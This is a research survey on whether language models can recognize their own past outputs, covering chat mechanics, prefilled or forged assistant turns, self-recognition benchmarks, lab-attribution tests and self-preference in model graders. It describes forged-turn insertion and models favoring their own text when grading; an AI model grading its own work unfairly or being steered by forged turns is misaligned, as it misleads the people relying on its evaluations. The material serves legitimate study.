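# Whether language models can recognize or disown their own past outputs

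## What counts as a model's own output

In research on language models, self-recognition is a model's ability to distinguish text it generated from text by people or other models. A language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on models trained to continue it as a helpful assistant would. People often ask these chatbots about authorship. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues recount in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) that when one of the literary magazine Granta's authors was accused in May 2026 of using AI, the magazine asked Claude whether AI had written the story. Other users ask whether the chatbot itself wrote a text, or whether it meant a remark that appears under its name. How far to trust the answer depends on what information the model has when asked and on what the asker means by "you".

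### From tokens to a transcript

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe the steps in *Where is the Mind?*. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of processing blocks. The weights, the numbers that govern those blocks, stay fixed after training. After the last block, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes roughly 300 runs.

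Each run of the model uses results saved from earlier runs. For every token, the attention layers (the parts of a block that move information between positions in the text) save a key vector, which works like an index entry, and a value vector, which holds the information itself. In Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the current leaders, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these key-value pairs (8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens). So a model in mid-conversation has much more to work with than the words alone. But it computes these vectors the same way for a sentence the user typed as for one it generated, and no step marks a token as "generated" or "only read". A provider can also discard the stored vectors and rebuild them from the transcript.

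Chat works, in effect, by rebuilding from the transcript. Developers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that it keeps nothing between requests and the developer sends the full conversation history every time. OpenAI also describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". When a user sends a third message, the model receives the first two messages, the replies to them and the new message, and reads all of it from the beginning.

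The transcript separates these pieces with role labels: "user" for what the person wrote, "assistant" for the model's replies, and "system" for the developer's standing instructions. The "assistant" label is the only built-in sign that the model wrote a turn, and it is weak evidence because whoever sends the request also fills in the labels. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and gives an example in which the developer writes one.

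Both companies can now store a conversation on their own servers, so the developer does not have to resend it. The provider then holds the transcript, which matters when its logs serve as evidence. The model still takes the earlier turns as input, and OpenAI bills for all of the previous tokens again at each turn.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which somewhat complicates what counts as their own output. OpenAI's interface returns that reasoning in encrypted form for the developer to send back with the next request, and some models can then read their reasoning from earlier turns. If the developer doesn't send it back, the model receives its earlier answer without the steps that led to it.

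A prefill is text that someone else places in an assistant turn, so that the model reads it as its own. Anthropic's documentation uses the word more narrowly, for text at the end of the transcript that Claude must continue. For example, a developer who wants a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question can end the request with "The answer is (" in the assistant's turn, and the model supplies the letter. Claude models up to version 4.5 accept this kind of prefill. Later ones return an error, but developers can still write any previous assistant turn themselves. Researchers mostly use the word in the wider sense, as do the sections that follow.

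### What saved chats and memory add

Consumer apps partly make up for this forgetfulness with memory features. When OpenAI launched memory for ChatGPT in April 2024, the app saved short notes, usually at the user's request. OpenAI acknowledges in *Dreaming* that using it could feel like talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. A year later, the company added a background process that condenses many past chats into a running summary, and in 2026 it rebuilt the system around that process. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* still warns that memory does not retain every detail of every conversation and that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response.

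Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two separate functions in Claude. One searches the user's past chats and brings relevant passages into the current one, with the search visible on screen. The other saves topics such as the user's job, projects and preferred working style.

Searching past chats is much more useful than saved notes for establishing authorship. If the search finds the old chat, the model can read a labelled transcript from the provider's own storage, which is decent evidence that a Claude model wrote the passage for this user. A saved note might record that the user prefers short emails, but it will rarely preserve the wording of an email Claude drafted.

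If a search of past chats doesn't find a text, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't write it. Claude's search excludes incognito chats and covers either one project at a time or the chats outside projects. It also covers only the user's own conversations, so a teacher's search would not find an essay that the same model wrote for a student the night before. Anything the search does find reaches the model as more text in the transcript, not as a memory of writing it.

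### Five meanings of "own"

Suppose a user has Claude Opus 5 write an opinion piece, later pastes it into a chat with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and asks, "Did you write this?" The question has at least five readings, and the correct answer depends on which one is meant.

| Meaning of "own" | The text is the model's own if | Correct answer for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | the model generated it earlier in this chat | No |
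| Same model version | the same weights generated it | No |
| Same model family | a model of the same line generated it | Yes |
| Same persona | a model generated it while acting as the same character | Yes, if Opus 5 wrote as Claude and not in some other role |
| Same provider | any model of the same company generated it | Yes |

If another version of the model wrote a piece, Opus 5.5 could truthfully say that it did not write it, but that answer would badly mislead an editor who wants to know whether a machine did. The definition of "own output" also matters because the evidence may support a claim under one definition and not another. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 names the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but this does not guarantee that it can tell its own sentences from its predecessor's.

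An output can also be a model's own in one sense but not in another in other ways. Some services route a single conversation between a standard model and a reasoning model, so two versions write different turns under the same label. Conversely, the same weights can generate replies as Claude in one chat and as a pirate in the next, if a developer instructs the model to do so.

Philosophers have also debated which processes and outputs belong to the same mind, if there are minds here at all. Beckmann and Butlin call this the individuation problem. Hardware is a poor basis for an answer, since successive turns of one chat may run on servers in different states, and each server handles many chats at once. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that users talk to virtual entities tied to a thread of conversation. On his view, the conversation survives a switch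 of model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the "virtual instance", which is one model as it runs on one conversation, so switching models introduces a second individual. They also take seriously two views that involve the model's persona. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all such lasting entities. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a chat to the next, and that this is too weak a connection for anything to persist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the attention channels carry far more information than the transcript does.

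Authorship does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because each row of the table lists which program produced the text and where. The dispute does explain why a chatbot's "I" can change in meaning. Murray Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) examines chatbot replies in which "I" sometimes refers to the underlying model and sometimes to something confined to the current conversation.

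Training can also determine what a model means by "I", as Hao and Ho (2026) showed in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They fine-tuned copies of five open-weight models, using 1,200 short dialogues for each definition of "I": the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues stated what the model is and when it ends, and expressed no wishes. The researchers then described an identical deployment running elsewhere and asked whether it was the model itself. Before this training, fewer than 1% of responses said yes. Afterwards, the rate was 70% for copies that identified with their weights, 83% for preferences and zero for the running process. Copies trained on the family definition said yes in 39% of responses, and when they did not, they typically described both deployments as parts of one lineage.

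This forced choice was about a deployment, not a text, so it bears on authorship only by analogy. Still, it suggests that two models with the same evidence about a passage could give opposite answers to "did you write this?" because they had learned different definitions of "you". Hao and Ho add that the published rulebooks for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models leave the definition open.

### Three questions about authorship

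Research on this subject asks models three different things, and success at one of them does not carry over to the others.

The first question is whether the model wrote a text that arrives with no history. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked this in its simplest form by showing each model a passage and having it answer yes or no. The model has only the wording to go on. It usually doesn't see the prompt that produced the passage, which strongly affects the wording.

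The second is whether an earlier assistant turn in the current conversation is genuine. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability prefill awareness and studies three places where someone can insert text: the model's reasoning, the opening words of its answer, and a complete earlier turn. The model can see what came before the doubtful passage, so it can in principle compare the passage with what it would have written there. Wang and colleagues ask the model afterwards whether the text was its own, to be answered "me" or "not me". They separately record whether the model drifts back to its usual view, since it may do that without reporting that the text was foreign.

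The third question, whether the model meant what it said, is the hardest to pin down because no log records an intention. One approach is to look inside the model for signs that it had settled on what to write before it wrote the first word. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) finds such signs for the topic of a reply. Another approach is to look for consistency. Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which a model chose the same option across seven phrasings (independent or blockbuster games, for instance), so they could say with some confidence when an inserted answer went against the model's own preference.

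A text can express a model's view without being its output, and the reverse is also possible. When Wang and colleagues insert text arguing for the option the model already prefers, the turn is forged but expresses the model's view. When a novelist asks a chatbot for a villain's speech, the speech is genuine output, but few people would say the chatbot meant it.

### Errors and how to count them

A model makes a false claim when it says it wrote or intended text that it did not, and a false denial when it says it did not write or intend text that it did. A false claim can lead a school to find a student guilty of cheating on an essay the student wrote honestly. A false denial can leave a customer unable to show that a company's chatbot gave bad advice.

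Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, hides which error a model makes. Bai and colleagues built sets of 1,000 texts with 100 from each of ten models. A model that answers "no" every time, without reading anything, is right about the 900 texts by others and wrong about its own 100. That gives it 90% accuracy and no ability whatever. Balanced accuracy removes the illusion by averaging the two groups separately:

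balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of own texts it claims + share of others' texts it disclaims)

The model that always answers "no" gets ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%, which is chance level. A model that always answers "yes" also gets 50%, although its plain accuracy is 10%.

The definition of "own" also affects the scores. Three of the ten models in that study came from OpenAI (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5). If GPT-5 recognized OpenAI's style perfectly and claimed all 300 texts in it, 200 of those claims would be false, because the study counts only the exact version as "self". GPT-5's plain accuracy would be 80%, lower than that of a model that rejects every text without reading it. Its balanced accuracy would be about 89%, or 100% if "own" meant the provider.

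Even balanced accuracy combines two rates into one number, so it helps to see both. Wang and colleagues report 67.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 in one condition, where it never denied writing its own turns but detected only about 35% of inserted passages. A model that was quicker to label text as inserted could get the same score while disowning many turns it had written.

Two further measures describe the model's predictions instead of its answers. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to a token. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, a token to which the model gave a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69, and one to which it gave 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. Entropy describes the whole distribution before the next token arrives. Asvin G. and Lindsey compute it in the standard way:

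H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If a model gives one token 98% and another 2%, the entropy is about 0.1 nats. If it spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, the entropy is 4.6. Put another way, entropy is the surprisal the model should expect on average.

These quantities help distinguish on-policy text, which the model itself generated in the given context, from off-policy text, which came from anywhere else. When software samples from a model's distribution without altering it, the average surprisal of the tokens matches the average entropy over a long enough text. A passage with surprisal far above the entropy therefore probably came from another source or another context. But a model's own essay becomes less predictable to it without the original prompt, so high surprisal doesn't rule out the model as the author of a text found without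 its prompt. Low surprisal is even weaker evidence about authorship, because some text, such as the end of a well-known proverb, is easy to predict no matter who wrote it.

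## Asking a model whether it wrote a text

The most direct test of self-recognition is to show a model a text and ask whether it wrote the text. Some researchers report that leading models recognize their own writing well above chance, while others find almost no ability. Much of this disagreement comes from how they ask the question. Models also have tendencies that can look like recognition or hide it, such as claiming whichever text is longer or better, or never claiming any text.

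### Paired and single texts

In the paired format, a model sees a text it wrote and another written to the same instructions by a different model or a person, and must pick its own. In the single-text format, it sees one text and answers yes or no when asked whether it wrote it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used both formats with summaries of news articles.

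The paired format keeps a model from denying that it wrote either text, but many models favor the text in one position. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, GPT-4 changed which summary it chose in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Researchers therefore usually show each pair in both orders and average the results, so a model that always picks the first text scores 50%.

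Most models are better at picking their own text from a pair than at judging whether they wrote a single text. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues compared the two formats in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), testing 21 models on summaries, chat replies, answers to sensitive questions and code. On pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked their own text about 80% of the time or more for every kind of text. On single texts, most models scored near 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first on pairs, ranked eighth.

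Part of the reason is that a pair contains about twice as much text and lets the model compare two styles side by side. A single text also requires a threshold for saying yes, and a pair does not. Some simple mathematics shows how much this matters. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, assume that a model gives each text a score for how much it seems like its own. Scores for other authors' texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for its own texts have the same spread but mean X. The model picks the text with the higher score, so its accuracy on pairs is

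accuracy = Φ(X / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If X is 1, the model is right about 76% of the time.

Under the same assumptions, a model shown a single text says yes whenever the text's score passes a threshold. With the best threshold, halfway between the two means, a model with X = 1 gets a balanced accuracy of 69%. If the threshold is 3, the model says yes to only about 2% of its own texts and its balanced accuracy drops to 51%, although it distinguishes the texts as well as before. A balanced accuracy near 50% on single texts can therefore mean either that a model cannot distinguish its own texts from others or that it almost never says yes.

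### Conflicting results from 2024

Panickssery and colleagues tested models on summaries of 2,000 news articles. Without any special training, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also scored above 50% overall, but Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its summaries only from human ones. When the models were shown a single text, only GPT-4 showed any real ability to recognize whether it was its own.

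Davidson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a test based on the security questions banks use. Each of ten models wrote 500 questions meant to reveal whether a copy of itself was answering. Many asked for something arbitrary, such as an invented creature with three unique powers. All ten models then answered a sample of the questions without knowing their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or company, then asked each model to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

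No model consistently recognized its own answers. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only 30% of the time. Weaker models regularly claimed the answers of stronger ones, and all ten models had roughly the same order of preference. When Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer was better instead of which was their own, the pattern barely changed. They concluded that the models were picking the best answer.

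They also found some cues that did point to the author. Llama 3 70B tended to open by complimenting the user, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a mild refusal before answering anyway. With answers limited to 100 words, Claude 3 Opus recognized 82% of its answers that had a chatty opening and 62% of those without one. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 80% and 67%. Both models therefore stayed above chance even without these openings, which fits poorly with a complete absence of self-recognition, though both were among the stronger models in the group.

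Ackerman and Panickssery studied a single small model, Llama 3 8B, in two versions. The chat version could distinguish its own text from human text. The base version, which has not gone through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could not. This suggests that the chat version had become familiar with its own style during that later training. It could also distinguish its text from that of comparable models when it saw them in pairs, but this ability shrank when the researchers equalized the lengths. (They went on to look for the source of the ability inside the model, which a later section covers.)

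### Habitual denial and over-claiming

Bai and colleagues published the best-known negative result in October 2025. Ten models from eight companies wrote stories, technical explanations and opinion essays from 20 prompts, at about 100 words and again at about 500. Each model then judged, one text at a time, whether it had written each of the texts. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, both below the 90% a model would get by always answering "no".

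The drop seems strange because longer texts contain more clues to style. A large part of it comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which claimed most of the 500-word texts, whoever had written them. Gemini must also have the lowest score on those texts, 11.4%, since only a model that claimed nearly every text could score so low. GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all texts. When the researchers asked it who it was, it said it was Claude in half of its replies.

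DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5 and Grok 4 did the opposite and almost never claimed a text as their own. GPT-5's written reasoning included the statement that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". That policy is sensible when a user might act on the answer, but it means the test can't show whether the model is able to recognize its own writing. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have deliberately trained their models not to recognize themselves, to avoid an appearance of self-consciousness.

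Their results do not rule out a modest ability to recognize their own texts in the models that did answer yes. Bai and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of its own texts that it recognizes. Every model scored below 30%, which they treat as a sign of failure. But a model that claimed 70% of its own texts and 40% of everyone else's would have an F1 score of 26% in this experiment, although its balanced accuracy would be 65%.

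They also ran a harder test in which each model had to choose the author of a text from a list of all ten models. Accuracy was between 10% and 11% at both lengths, where guessing gives 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the attributions went to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of them, and just four of the ten models ever named themselves. The written reasoning of several models associated GPT and Claude with good writing. GPT-5 at times dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name, because it had learned of no such model in training. This test therefore measures what models believe about brands as well as whether they recognize a style. (Newer models are much better at naming the company behind a text, as the next section describes.)

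In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) repeated the single-text test with short Python programs. Five models judged solutions to three sets of programming problems, and their balanced accuracy ranged from 49% to 58% across the 15 combinations of model and problem set. Plain accuracy ranged from 38% to 67%, mostly because the models differed in how readily they said yes. GPT-5 claimed none of 1,668 programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed at most 6% on any set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast claimed between 58% and 97%. The best result was Grok 4 Fast's on data-analysis problems, where it claimed 89% of its own programs and 72% of other models'.

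Even balanced accuracy cannot show whether a model like GPT-5, which never answers yes, can tell its own text from others'. Panickssery and colleagues had already found a way around this problem with GPT-4, which was almost as unlikely to answer yes. On average, it gave a probability below 20% that it had written a summary, whether the summary was its own or another author's. They compared the probability it gave for its own summary of an article with the one it gave for a rival's, so the result didn't depend on the threshold for a yes. This is one reason they found some ability in the single-text format, where later researchers who counted only yes and no answers found little. The method requires access to a model's output probabilities, which many companies do not provide.

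### Length and documentation in code

In the paired format, the same five models' scores differed widely, but could also depend on the opponent. Barkhordar and Thapa report that GPT-5 picked its own program over Grok 4 Fast's 81.9% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 picked its own only about 30% of the time against any opponent. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.9% against DeepSeek-V3 and 31.5% against GPT-5.

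Length predicts these results well. Across 14 combinations of judge and opponent, accuracy correlated at r = 0.93 with how often the judge's own solution was longer. Models whose code was longer in 89% to 97% of pairs scored 79% to 84%, while those with longer code in 2% to 11% of pairs scored 29% to 41%. Always choosing the longer program would have been right on 97.5% of the pairs on which GPT-5 scored 81.9%.

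Longer programs in this experiment usually had more documentation, meaning notes and labels that help a human reader but do not affect what the program does. To separate length from documentation, Barkhordar and Thapa normalized the code by removing comments, descriptions and type labels, replacing local variable names with generic ones and standardizing the layout. The normalized programs passed the same tests as before.

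Most of the apparent recognition disappeared when the researchers repeated twelve of their comparisons on normalized code. In four, a model looked for its own program, and in eight, it looked for the program of a named model. Ten of the results fell between 44% and 58% and did not differ reliably from chance. GPT-5 dropped from 81.9% to 45.2% against Grok 4 Fast, even though its programs were still the longer ones in most pairs, so it had probably relied on documentation rather than length. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 30.5% to 56.5% against GPT-5. The two results that still differed from chance followed the remaining length differences. In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 still claimed GPT-5's longer programs and scored 35.3%.

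A simple statistical classifier, which Barkhordar and Thapa trained on short sequences of characters, still identified GPT-5's normalized code in 93% to 96% of pairs, so the models did not fail for lack of evidence. The untrained models could not use that evidence when simply asked. A small ability is still possible, because the margins of error on the ten results extend up to 14 percentage points from chance.

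Scores below 50% are also informative, because random guessing should score about 50%. When GPT-5.3-Codex had to pick out the program by Claude Opus 4.6 from pairs in which Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had written the other, it was right only 7.8% of the time. It could evidently distinguish the two styles but attached the wrong name to them, perhaps because it associated Claude with writing documentation. Claude Haiku 4.5 includes documentation in 98% of its programs, but Claude Opus 4.6 almost never did in this experiment. Averaging such a low score with high ones would hide the consistent error and make the model appear to be guessing.

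### Apparent quality

Length and documentation may matter because they make a text look better. St. Amand and colleagues tested the more general idea that models claim whatever looks like good work. They measured quality with Elo ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. They then fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = α + β × (judge's rating − other author's rating)

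Here α is the accuracy expected against an equally rated opponent, and β measures how strongly accuracy depends on the difference in quality. When the models saw ordinary pairs of texts, α averaged 0.60 and β was 0.15 per 100 rating points. A typical model would therefore pick its own text 75% of the time against an opponent rated 100 points lower, 60% of the time against an equal and 45% of the time against one rated 100 points higher.

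St. Amand and colleagues found further evidence for this when they gave models the same pairs and asked which text was better. How often a model preferred its own text predicted 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it claimed that text, depending on the kind of text.

The difference in quality ratings explains only about a quarter to a third of the variation in a given model's accuracy. Against equally rated opponents, 17 of 23 model configurations did reliably better than chance on pairs of texts. Some models count twice because the researchers ran them with and without step-by-step reasoning. Estimated accuracy on these pairs is 78% for Qwen3 80B, 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72% for Claude Opus 4.1, but only 53% for GPT-4.1. On single texts, the average is 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1 does best, at about 62%.

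These remaining results are the best evidence that some models really recognize their own writing, but they probably overstate the ability. Arena ratings combine votes on all kinds of requests, so two models with equal ratings can still differ in how well they summarize an article. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for length, which had a large effect in the experiments on code. When they compared only models within 20 rating points of each other, some still beat chance, but few comparisons remained, and a larger share of them were between models from the same company.

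### How far the explanations go

Length, quality and reluctance explain most of the disagreement. Quality explains why strong models seem to recognize themselves and weak ones seem to mistake others' work for their own. In code, length and documentation explain the same pattern. Reluctance explains why GPT-5 can pick out its own code 82% of the time in one set of pairs, yet deny having written any of it when shown the programs one at a time.

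GPT-4's 73.5% accuracy in 2024 is harder to explain. Human raters preferred its summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%, so claiming the better summary would have raised its score. But if GPT-4 did this, it should have rejected Llama 2's summaries more easily than GPT-3.5's, and Panickssery and colleagues found that it did no better with them. Some of its accuracy may therefore have come from recognizing its own style.

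Results also depend on whose text the model's own is compared with. All three models in that experiment found human summaries the easiest to distinguish from their own, but a model can reject a human text without knowing its own style, by noticing that a machine did not write it. This limits what one recent benchmark, *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), can show. It had 18 models continue short passages and paired each continuation with the original human one. After seeing one pair, the model had to say which of the two authors it was, or match the two authors to a new pair of texts, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

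Li and colleagues report that models covered at most 46% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score on all but two of the abilities scored against chance. Self-recognition was not one of the two exceptions, so average accuracy on it was at most about 73%. All three people in a pilot study got every item right, after which the researchers assumed a human score of 100%. Three people are too few to establish that figure, but the models clearly had room to improve, even on this easier kind of comparison.

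None of the experiments covers the leading models of late 2026:

| Study | Models that judged their own text | Other authors | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B | Models and people | Both |
| Davidson and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus; GPT-4 and GPT-3.5; Gemini 1.0 Pro; Llama 3 8B and 70B; Mixtral 8x22B; Command R+ | Models | Mainly two to five texts |
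| Ackerman and Panickssery | Llama 3 8B, chat and base | Models and people | Both |
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5; Claude Sonnet 4; Gemini 2.5 Flash; Kimi K2; DeepSeek-V3; GLM-4.5; Qwen3-235B; Grok 4 | Models | Single |
| St. Amand and colleagues | 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3 80B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 | Models | Both |
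| Barkhordar and Thapa | GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3 | Models | Both |
| Li and colleagues | 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B | People | Pairs |

In the third column's comparisons, the newest models that judged their own work date from 2025. A stronger model would probably score higher against the same opponents, but that alone would not show better self-recognition. In St. Amand and colleagues' data, accuracy on pairs rose with a model's Arena rating (correlations of 0.58 to 0.80), but when opponents had similar ratings, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.27.

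### Self-preference

Companies increasingly use language models to grade the output of other models, so it matters whether a model that recognizes its own text also favors it. A model shows self-preference when it rates its own output above others' that people consider equally good. Panickssery and colleagues found self-preference in all three models they tested, and the bias was larger than the differences in quality that human raters saw.

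To find out whether models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were over 90% accurate, and the better a model recognized its summaries, the more it preferred them. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the names when telling the models who had written each summary. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary that carried their own name.

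Bai and colleagues object that self-recognition can hardly explain why models favor their own text if they do not recognize it. They suggest that models favor styles that are familiar from training. St. Amand and colleagues tested both explanations by training GPT-OSS 20B to identify text by another model, Qwen3 30B, as its own. When GPT-OSS later ranked answers from many models, it placed Qwen's 1.14 positions higher on average than before. Training it to identify its own text correctly had raised its own answers by up to 0.76 positions. Its preference thus followed whichever text it had learned to call its own, but Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own text lower after most kinds of self-recognition training.

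These experiments show that recognition can produce self-preference after training, but a model without that training may favor its own work for other reasons. In the experiments on code, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its own program above DeepSeek-V3's in 75% of pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 itself preferred the Claude program in about 64%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also favored documented programs when other models had written both. Its preference for its own code disappeared once Barkhordar and Thapa removed the documentation and other surface features.

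## Naming the developer behind a text

The leading models of late 2026 can usually name the company whose model wrote a text, if that company is Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. A year earlier, ten models did no better than guessing when they had to pick a text's author from a list. But the newer models rarely name the exact version, and they have no advantage with their own writing.

Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 developers write from the same 75 prompts, 25 each for short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. The median length was about 2,000 words for the stories and about 900 to 1,000 for the other pieces. Five models then read the 2,542 texts one at a time and had to name the developer, the model family and the exact version. They had no web access, list of candidates or samples for comparison. Each model listed features of the text, with quotations, before answering.

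| Model that judged | Right lab: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Right lab: other eight labs' texts | Exact version: all texts | Right lab: texts by its own lab | Right lab: texts it wrote itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% | 99.3% | Wrote none |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% | 95.7% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 94.7% | 86.7% |
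| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 82.7% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 0% |

Fable 5.2 misidentified the developer of only two of 973 texts from the three big labs. Opus 5.5 named the right one of these labs for 98.2% of opinion pieces in seven other languages, including Hindi and Japanese.

The models were much worse with the other eight labs and often credited those labs' texts to a bigger lab. Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% of the time when it answered "OpenAI". These percentages would be higher where most AI text comes from the big three, since Anthropic's models wrote only about 12% of the texts in this experiment.

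The prompt also told the models that an AI had written the text. An editor in Granta's position would first need to find out whether that was true. In a separate experiment, Opus 5.5 mislabelled only about 0.1% of 9,687 human-written English texts as AI prose.

### Why a model knows the family but not the version

Language models more often correctly name the model behind a text when that model has been public longer. Fable 5.2 named the exact version for 64% of texts by the three oldest models, which came out before mid-2025. Judging from the totals, it did so for about a quarter of texts by the seven models from the second half of 2025. For the 24 models released in 2026, Fable 5.2 named the right version for one text out of 1,792, and Opus 5.5 for none. Usually they named an older model from the same lab instead.

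This pattern fits how models learn about each other. The web now contains a lot of AI writing, some of it labeled with the model that wrote it, so a new model can learn during training what Claude or GPT text looks like. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31% of the better-quality web text from August 2026. But the new model's training data includes its predecessors' writing and no text labeled as its own, because nobody can post a model's writing before the model exists.

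Knowing a lab's earlier models is enough to name the lab behind text from a newer model, because style changes slowly between versions. Opus 5.5 named OpenAI for 94.7% of texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Google for 98.7% of texts by Gemini 4 Argon, although both models came out after Opus 5.5.

Release dates can't be the whole explanation. Fable 5.2's training data runs to June 2026, and eight of the 24 models came out between January and April of that year. A few months of public use was evidently not enough for it to learn to distinguish those versions. The training data may have contained too little text labeled with their names, or the versions may write too much like their predecessors.

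### A different question from "did you write this?"

Opus 5.5 and Argon each named the right lab less often for their own texts than for those of any other model from the three big labs. If they had some special familiarity with their own style, they should have done best on their own texts. Fable 5.2 and Argon both recognized Opus 5.5's texts as Anthropic's more reliably than Opus 5.5 did, and Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both identified the lab behind Argon's texts more reliably than Argon did. Each model wrote only about 75 texts, so the figures are rough (for Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 74% to 90%), but they show no sign that either model has an advantage on its own texts.

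GPT-6.1 Sol, the apparent exception, did best on OpenAI's texts, but it answered "OpenAI" for 1,808 of the 2,542 texts, and about 14% of those answers were correct. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" 99% of the time. It never named DeepSeek as the developer behind a DeepSeek model's text, even when it had written the text itself.

A model can be excellent at identifying which lab a text came from without being able to tell whether it wrote the text itself. Suppose Opus 5.5 had claimed as its own every text that it attributed to Anthropic. It attributed 689 texts to Anthropic and had written 62 of them, so 91% of its claims would have been false. Its balanced accuracy would still have been about 79%, because it would have claimed most of its own texts and rejected about three quarters of the others. A model could therefore get a respectable self-recognition score just by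 recognizing the style that its developer's models share.

Identifying the lab whose model wrote a text is enough for a teacher who wants to know whether a student used Claude, but it helps little when a company must establish whether a particular model gave a customer a particular piece of advice.

### The features models cite

Desai and colleagues also used the models' explanations to build a profile of each lab's writing. They split the explanations into separate observations, grouped those that described the same habit and counted how often each habit came up for each lab. The three strongest models gave largely the same descriptions:

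- GPT models hedge their claims, point out gaps in the evidence instead of inventing details, and like aphorisms. They use curly quotation marks and leave out the comma before "and" in a list.
- Claude models treat opposing views charitably, write with dry wit and end quietly. They put spaces around dashes.
- Gemini models pile up adjectives and clichés, and invent named sources and quotations in news articles. They mix curly and straight quotation marks.

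One model attributed a story to Gemini 3 Flash with 40% confidence. In its explanation, the apostrophes were more specific to Gemini than the style, which could fit several models. Clues like that are fragile, since a word processor can convert every quotation mark when someone pastes in the text. A model's explanation also may not match how it reached its answer. But simple statistics on word frequency and punctuation also separate the three labs, so their styles do differ, whichever differences the models use. In every genre, each Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own lab.

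### Trained classifiers

A chatbot that names the lab behind a text is using knowledge it happened to pick up, while a classifier learns the task from labelled examples. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles* describes a classifier that distinguishes ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek even after someone rephrases or translates their texts. The researchers who built it were right only 60% to 70% of the time when they tried to choose between two models themselves.

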